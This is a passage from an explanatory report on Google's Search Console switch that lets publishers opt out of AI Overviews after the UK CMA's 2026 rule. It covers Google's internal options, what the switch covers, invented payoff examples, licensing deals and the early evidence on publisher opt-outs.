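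By June, the CMA considered the burden "unlikely to be high", partly because Google had announced in March that it was already developing an opt-out. This is weak evidence, since a company that expects a legal order may start an expensive project early. The existing nosnippet system and the speed of the work are better reasons to doubt that the burden was high. Google began testing its switch 16 weeks after Connal spoke, although its engineers had probably started well before the speech.

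### The six options of April 2024

Google was already considering how to give publishers control a month before AI Overviews launched in the United States. Its presentation *Search (incl SGE) Publisher Controls*, dated 12 April 2024, sets out six options. SGE was the earlier name for AI Overviews. The Department of Justice published the presentation during the court hearings on how to remedy Google's search monopoly.

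| Option | What publishers would get |
|---|---|
| 1 | No new control |
| 2 | No new control, but a public explanation that nosnippet limits more than what Google displays |
| 3 | A way to exclude parts of their content from indexing, training and display |
| 4 | A way to leave features that answer questions directly, while keeping ordinary snippets and rankings |
| 5 | A way to keep their pages from appearing in AI summaries, though Google could still train on them |
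| 6 | A way to stop Google from grounding AI summaries in their pages |

The product team recommended option 2, at a minimum, as a "holding position". Google would "silently update" its public wording to make clear that nosnippet did more than hide the extract. The team advised against saying that the tag opted publishers out of training. It also advised against mentioning grounding, because that was "evolving into a space for monetization". According to a note in the presentation, there might be some flexibility on this last point.

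The slide also graded the options from "likely unstable" to "hard red line", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Thought On Six Options For Publishers Controlling AI* (2025). The blog listed option 2 as "likely unstable", so the team probably doubted that Google could refuse new controls for long. NDTV reported that the red line was letting publishers appear in Search without also supplying content for its AI features.

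Google told Bloomberg that the document was an early list of options and "doesn't reflect feasibility or actual decisions". That is a fair caution about a few slides, but the outcome matched their recommendation. Publishers got no new control when AI Overviews launched the following month, and Google continued to point them to nosnippet.

The presentation doesn't prove that the other options were easy to build. Bloomberg reported that Google also said giving publishers a choice would make it too complicated to train AI models for Search. But this technical reason can't explain why Google rejected option 5, which would have let it keep training on the pages.

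The comment about monetization suggests another motive. Brooke Hartley Moy, whose company Infactory works with publishers, told Bloomberg that publishers now hoped to sell access to their pages for grounding. If Google could use the pages anyway, publishers had less to bargain with. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that represents online creators, called the document "a little bit damning" because Google had known of several options and picked the one that best protected itself.

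Google also had its own evidence of why publishers might want to opt out. The CMA saw results from an internal Google experiment that, like Agarwal and Sen's, randomly showed or withheld AI Overviews. Clicks to publishers' sites fell when Google showed a summary, but the CMA redacted the percentage. The published text doesn't date the experiment, so the results may not have influenced the 2024 decision. They confirm Agarwal's guess that Google had run such a test, and they mean Google knew about the lost clicks while it was describing total clicks to websites as stable or telling the regulator how hard an opt-out would be.

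### From a promise to a switch

When the CMA published its draft in January 2026, Google said it was exploring ways to let sites opt out. In March, Google (2026) committed to developing an opt-out but gave no date.

On 3 June, the day the CMA imposed its rule, Google began testing the control with some site owners in the UK. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* describes a switch in Search Console that controls whether a site can appear in AI answers and help ground them. The switch combines options 5 and 6 from the 2024 presentation, the two that applied only to AI summaries.

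The switch is simple to use. Site owners go to "Search generative AI" in the Search Console settings and choose to include or exclude their pages, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*. Google includes every site by default.

The choices took effect from 17 June, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Deep Dive On Google Search Generative AI Controls*. Google says on its help page that it generally excludes pages within a day or two, but some take longer because older copies remain in its systems. A newspaper that withdraws a story over a legal complaint would notice that delay, but a gardening magazine probably wouldn't.

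Google's help page shows that the switch can apply to part of a site, although PPC Land (2026) wrote on launch day that it covered only entire domains. Search Console lets owners register part of a site, such as all the pages in one folder, as a separate property. Each property inherits the setting of the larger one it belongs to unless the owner changes it. The magazine could therefore take its lawn care folder out of AI answers and leave the rest of its site in.

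Site owners in the US and elsewhere had begun to see the switch by early August, according to Herdl's *Search Generative AI Controls rolling out beyond the UK*. Google completed the worldwide release on 31 August, according to Something Inc.'s *Google's generative AI search control*. Both companies are marketing agencies, but their dates fit Google's stated plan to test the switch in the UK before releasing it globally.

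Offering the control everywhere may also have saved Google some work. A control limited to what the British rule covered would have to check whether each searcher was in the UK. The CMA expected that check to cost little, because Google already knows its users' locations, but noted that a broader release could avoid the need for a separate British version.

### What the switch covers in December 2026

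Publishers who want to keep their pages away from as much of Google's AI as possible need to use two controls.

| Google's use of a page | Does the new switch stop it? |
|---|---|
| Text and source links in AI Overviews and AI Mode | Yes |
| AI Overviews in Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles | Yes |
| Ordinary search results and the rest of Discover | No, the page can still appear |
| Answers in the Gemini app | No, but Google-Extended does |
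| Training of future Gemini models | No, but Google-Extended does |
| What existing models have already learned | No, and no other control does |

9to5Google pointed out that the switch applies only to Google's search products, so it doesn't cover the Gemini app. If the magazine uses only this switch, someone who asks the Gemini app about dandelions could still get an answer grounded in the magazine's page.

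The switch also treats AI Overviews and AI Mode as one, so Google doesn't have to decide which feature a searcher is using when an AI Overview turns into an AI Mode conversation. The line between AI features and ordinary results is also becoming less clear. Southern (2026), in *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now*, noted that the switch was reaching site owners just as Top Stories boxes were appearing inside AI Overviews. Google has to decide whether a headline in such a box belongs to the news results or to the summary around it.

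Google has promised not to use the setting as a ranking signal outside its AI features, which the CMA's rule also requires. But Google told the CMA that a publisher who leaves AI Overviews has fewer chances to attract clicks, and that the lower traffic could affect its ranking. The CMA accepted that Google might not be able to prevent every such indirect effect.

By 5 December 2026, the switch had been available worldwide for three months. It works for whole sites and for sections that owners have registered separately. The CMA has given Google another three months to add control over single pages. Until Google does, if the magazine's page on weedkiller doses shares a folder with 200 other articles, using the switch to withdraw that page means withdrawing the other articles too or moving the page.

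## Does opting out help a publisher?

A publisher that opts out of Google's AI answers on its own will probably lose some visitors and win few back. When Google began testing the opt-out setting, it warned that sites that opt out get no traffic or impressions from its AI features. The AI Overview usually still appears, because Google can write it from other sites. Opting out can help if a publisher has something no other site can supply, or if enough competitors also opt out.

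### Two sites with the same advice

Suppose the gardening magazine and one rival are the only sites with good advice on lawns, and people make 500,000 searches a month about lawns. At the click rates in the first invented example, each site gets 20,000 visits from these searches if there is no AI Overview. If there is an AI Overview, each site gets 10,000 visits through its organic result, plus 2,000 through its source link if Google cites it.

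When one of the two sites opts out, Google writes the summary from the other, and half the people who would have clicked the link to the first site click the link to the second instead. When both opt out, Google has no good material for a summary and doesn't show one.

| Invented example, visits per month | Rival stays in | Rival leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Magazine stays in | Magazine 12,000, rival 12,000 | Magazine 13,000, rival 10,000 |
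| Magazine leaves | Magazine 10,000, rival 13,000 | Magazine 20,000, rival 20,000 |

If the magazine expects its rival to stay, it should stay too, because leaving would cut its visits from 12,000 to 10,000. The rival faces the same choice, so both stay and get 12,000 visits each, although each would get 20,000 if both left.

Once its rival has left, the magazine gains by leaving too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by staying in whatever the other does. With these numbers, leaving is the better bet for the magazine if the chance that its rival will leave is above about 22%.

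But many sites explain how to reseed a lawn. If ten of them give the same advice, the summary disappears only when all ten opt out. With the same payoffs, and if the other nine decide independently, the magazine should opt out only if each of them is at least about 85% likely to do so. The ten could agree to opt out together, but competition law restricts agreements between competitors.

### When the example fails

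The result depends on Google being able to replace what the magazine withholds. Suppose the magazine alone discovers that a popular weedkiller is poisoning dogs. Google can't summarize the findings without the article, so opting out could bring the magazine 20,000 visits whatever its rival does.

That advantage lasts only until another site reports the findings. The UK rule stops Google from getting the magazine's page through a third party, but Google can still cite a rival's article about the findings. Work that is hard to retell, such as a searchable database of lawnmower tests, stays exclusive for longer.

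The example also assumes that the magazine loses every reader who used its source link, but some of them might click its organic result instead. Wilson-Beales writes in his advice on Google's new click data that a site's clicks from AI features are the traffic it puts at risk by opting out, and that the actual loss may be smaller. If all 2,000 readers clicked the organic result, the magazine would lose no traffic by opting out.

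Visits are also worth more to some publishers than to others. Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* reported in June 2026 that some niche titles and those that rely on subscriptions might experiment with opting out, while publishers that depend on advertising had far less room to experiment. At the rates in the first example, 2,000 visits earn the magazine $140 a month. It would recover that if withholding its best guides persuaded three more people a month to buy a $50 subscription. This works only for guides that readers can't find elsewhere for free.

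### The case for using the right

A publisher that can't opt out has little bargaining power. A CMA spokesperson told Digiday that the new rule strengthens publishers' position with Google by giving them control over how AI features use their work. Threatening to opt out is most effective when the publisher's content is important to Google or when many publishers do it together. An unnamed executive said some large publishers had gone further and were modeling the effects of removing their sites from Google altogether.

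A publisher may also value control over its work for its own sake. If AI Overviews keep garbling its advice, it may want the page out of them even if it loses visitors as a result.

Tobitt (2026) reports in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* that senior publishers at Press Gazette's AI Summit in London on 30 June heard it would be a "travesty" if none of them used the opt-out. The panel included Ed Vaizey, a former UK culture minister, and executives from the Daily Mail and The Economist. Another panelist, Eugene Huang, co-founded Prorata, an AI company that sponsored the panel. He called the CMA's decision "pretty historic" but conceded that it didn't give the industry everything it wanted.

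The issue is urgent partly because of how regulators might interpret few publishers opting out. Stuart Forrest, who used to run audience development at Bauer Media, told Digiday he feared that hardly anyone would opt out and that Google would present this as proof that publishers were happy. In the two-site example, both sites stay in even though both would be better off without the summary, so low uptake would be poor evidence that publishers are happy.

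Forrest also wanted an opt-in system, under which Google would have to persuade publishers to take part. This would make a large difference in the example. If both sites started outside, joining alone would cut a site's visits from 20,000 to 13,000. Will Hayter, who leads the CMA's work on digital markets, thought the choice between opt-in and opt-out mattered less than people were suggesting. That is a reasonable view where many sites cover the same subject, because a new blog with no organic traffic to lose would join at once, and Google could write the summary from that.

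### The case against

Nick LeRoy, an independent search consultant, argued against opting out on commercial grounds in Search Engine Land's *Google just released an AI opt-out feature*. If the travel site Expedia opted out, he wrote, people would still plan vacations and Google would show them another company. The argument is strong for Expedia, which earns money when someone remembers its name and later books a trip, but weaker for a magazine, which needs people to visit its site.

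Legal scholars Cohen and Davies (2026) raise a different objection in *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews*. They argue that the main harm to competition comes from Google keeping readers on its own page. Google competes with publishers for those readers, but it puts its own answer at the top in a more attractive format than an organic result. An opt-out doesn't change this, and it puts publishers who opt out at a disadvantage because those who stay still get the source links.

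In Wolters Kluwer's *AI Overviews Are Harming Competition, Letting Publishers Opt-out Won’t Help*, Davies also describes several possible side effects of opting out. Summaries could get worse as good sources opt out, and they could become politically slanted if publishers on one side opt out more often than those on the other. Google might also credit the wrong site when a partner that hasn't opted out carries an article from a publisher that has.

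If publishers opting out makes the summaries noticeably worse, Google has a reason to offer them better terms to stay, so the opt-out gives them some power after all. Agarwal and Sen also warn that answers may deteriorate if many good publishers withhold their work. For a subject like lawns, though, Google would probably find a replacement source before anyone noticed a difference.

Cohen and Davies are right that one publisher's departure doesn't remove the summary above its organic result. Davies suggests that regulators consider stronger measures, either license fees or a temporary order limiting AI Overviews during an investigation. Unlike an opt-out, such an order could return visitors even to sites that took no action. It would also take the summaries away from people who find them useful.

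### Top Stories inside AI Overviews

News publishers now have more to lose by opting out of AI Overviews. Tobitt (2026) reported in *Google adds Top Stories links to many news-related AI summaries* that Google began putting the Top Stories box inside some AI Overviews in June 2026. The box appears there instead of further down the page, so readers see the headlines without scrolling. A search for "Burnham social care" on 30 July produced an overview with one introductory sentence, followed by links to articles from the BBC, The Guardian and Caring Times.

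NewzDash, which sells search tools to news publishers, examined results for trending news topics over the 30 days to 28 July. In the United Kingdom, 17.5% of Top Stories boxes were inside an AI Overview. The figure for the United States was 15.5%, according to Jarboe (2026) in *What Top Stories Inside AI Overviews Means For Publishers And Brands*. NewzDash checked more than 40 countries and found the new placement only in these two. Entertainment news was the most likely to appear there.

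A publisher that stays in benefits when the Top Stories box gets the better position, but one that opts out could lose the box altogether on those searches, because Google doesn't repeat it below the summary. For a British news site that gets 100,000 visits a month from Top Stories boxes on trending topics, opting out would put about 17,500 visits at risk if boxes in both positions attract equal numbers of clicks.

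*AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot* (Southern, 2026) raised the possibility in late July that sites that opt out could lose their place in Top Stories. Google had not confirmed this by 1 December, according to Wilson-Beales, and its general statements leave the question open. Google says that sites that opt out get no impressions from its AI features, which would seem to include anything shown inside an AI Overview. But it also says that the setting doesn't affect rankings outside those features, and Top Stories existed long before them. If sites that opt out do lose their place, the CMA may have to decide whether this is a normal consequence of opting out or a penalty for it.

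Using Google-Extended instead doesn't remove a site from these boxes, Jarboe notes.

The switch also covers AI features in Discover. On most of the publisher sites Wilson-Beales checked, these features accounted for a large share of Discover visibility but a much smaller share of clicks. A publisher that looks only at impressions could overestimate how much Discover traffic it would lose by opting out.

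### Licensing deals

Google has started paying some news publishers, which gives them another reason not to opt out. It launched its News AI pilot on 10 December 2025 with a small group that included The Washington Post, The Guardian, El País and The Times of India, according to *Google News GAI Features* (Schwartz, 2026). The Financial Times announced its own deal on 11 February 2026. On 15 October, Google expanded the pilot to more than 400 publications, including CNN, Axios, Forbes and local American newsrooms.

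Outsiders know little about the terms. Tobitt reported that the deals are believed to involve cash, and that they include extended rights to display articles, along with technical feeds for delivering them. When Jon Slade, chief executive of the Financial Times, announced its deal, he said "we don't yet know precisely where this will take us".

Google uses the licensed articles in three Google News features: story previews, audio briefings, and article cards with generated graphics. These features are separate from AI Overviews and AI Mode, so the payments don't appear to cover the use that most publishers complain about.

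Google's pilot deals may still affect whether a publisher can leave AI Overviews. Tobitt wrote in July, citing the New York Post, that Google had reportedly threatened to exclude publishers from the pilot if they opted out. The subheading of her article made the stronger claim that the new deals mean publishers can't opt out. Under the reported threat, a publisher could still opt out but would lose its deal. No contract has been published, so the report of a threat is the safer version to rely on. It is unclear whether Google applied the condition to the publications that joined in October.

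The UK rule bans Google from penalizing publishers who opt out, but refusing them a commercial deal may not count as a penalty.

Google can change the outcome of the two-site example by paying only one site. If the rival has already opted out, the magazine would gain 7,000 visits, worth $490 a month, by opting out too. If Google pays the magazine more than that to stay, the AI Overview remains, and the rival gets nothing in return for giving up its source link. With ten interchangeable sites, Google would still need to pay only one of them.

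Agarwal and Sen see other limits to licensing. A payment may replace lost advertising revenue, but it doesn't bring a publisher new subscribers or information about what its readers like. It could also leave publishers dependent on Google for money as well as visitors. Large publishers can negotiate, but small ones have little leverage, so the gardening magazine could lose readers to AI Overviews without receiving an offer.

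### One site that left

Only one site's opt-out from Google's AI features has been measured. The site got an estimated 21% of its search clicks from those features. After the switch became available worldwide, its owner, Cyrus Shepard, who writes a newsletter about search, opted it out for 28 days. Shepard (2026) reports in *We Opted Out of Google AI Search* that the site's impressions in AI features fell from between 500 and 1,000 a day to zero within an hour. The site kept first place in the organic results for the search he used as an example. When he opted back in, the impressions returned almost as quickly.

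Search Console didn't yet separate clicks from AI features, so Shepard compared the site's total clicks when it appeared in those features and when it didn't. He estimated that people had clicked its links in AI features 0.9% of the time, about twice the site's overall rate. He also found that its ordinary organic results got about 2% more clicks while the site was in AI answers, perhaps because people trust a site more when they see it twice. That raised his estimate of the features' total contribution from 21% to 23%.

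These percentages are based on very few clicks. At a 0.9% click-through rate, the site's 500 to 1,000 daily impressions produced five to nine clicks, and all its search results together produced perhaps 20 to 40. The main loss is large enough to take seriously, although a seasonal change could explain some of it. The 2% effect on organic results is less than one click a day, which ordinary variation could easily produce.

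Shepard warns against applying his numbers to other sites. He had worked on getting his own site cited in AI answers, and a site that Google rarely cites would have less to lose by opting out. His result does suggest that most readers who can't find a source link don't click the organic result instead, because total clicks would have barely changed if they had.

### News sites that blocked AI crawlers

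An older study measured what happened when newspapers used robots.txt to block crawlers from AI companies such as OpenAI. This was a different control from Google's switch, and the study's main analysis stops in May 2024, when AI Overviews launched in the United States.

*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) followed 30 large newspaper sites, 24 of which eventually blocked at least one AI crawler. Those 24 did so at different times, so the researchers could compare each one's traffic with that of sites that had not yet blocked crawlers or never did. Weekly visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of blocking.

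The estimated drops in traffic were similar in three datasets, including one that recorded the browsing of American households and therefore contained no crawler visits. However, the margin of error ruled out zero effect in only one of the three. After about 20 weeks, the estimated loss was no longer statistically significant. In a wider sample of 500 news sites, the loss was clearest among the 50 largest, and sites ranked below 100 showed no drop.

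The researchers checked whether anything else had changed when the sites blocked the crawlers. Nineteen of the 24 had made no other change to robots.txt, and visits had not been falling beforehand. The researchers suggest that chatbots mentioned the newspapers less often after the block, so fewer people thought of visiting them. Six weeks seems fast for that, because blocking a crawler doesn't remove articles from a model already trained on them.

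The study gives large newspapers some reason to be cautious about disappearing from AI products. It offers little evidence about what they would lose by leaving AI Overviews, and even less about what a small gardening magazine would lose.

### How many publishers have left

Google has not published a count of sites that have opted out, but available reports suggest that few large publishers have. In June, Paul Bannister of Raptive doubted that anyone would use the control. By autumn, Chris Dicker, whose company owns the review site Trusted Reviews, said that "everyone is holding off" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out*). Josh Muncke of The Economist Group, who sat on the "travesty" panel, said his team had not tested the control either.

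Publishers' main reason for not opting out was a lack of data. Dicker said they didn't want to switch off a large part of their activity without knowing how much traffic it brought. Phil Andraos of Reuters had told Digiday in June that with enough data his company could decide "very quickly". Carly Steven of the Daily Mail said publishers still need to be where readers spend their time, a reason that click data won't remove.

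David Buttle, who founded a publisher coalition that works on AI standards, thinks Google wants to send publishers just enough visitors that they stay without being paid. According to Abu-Fadel, Buttle also argued that a single switch for several features, including those in Discover, makes opting out harder.

The click data arrived on 1 December, so publishers can now see how many clicks they would put at risk by opting out. To find out how many they would lose, they could repeat Shepard's test on one section. The magazine could withdraw its lawn care folder for a month, leave its rose folder in, and compare the change in total search clicks to each. Since Shepard's impressions came back quickly, a short test shouldn't do much harm. It would measure the effect of opting out while competitors stay in, but not the effect if competitors opted out too.
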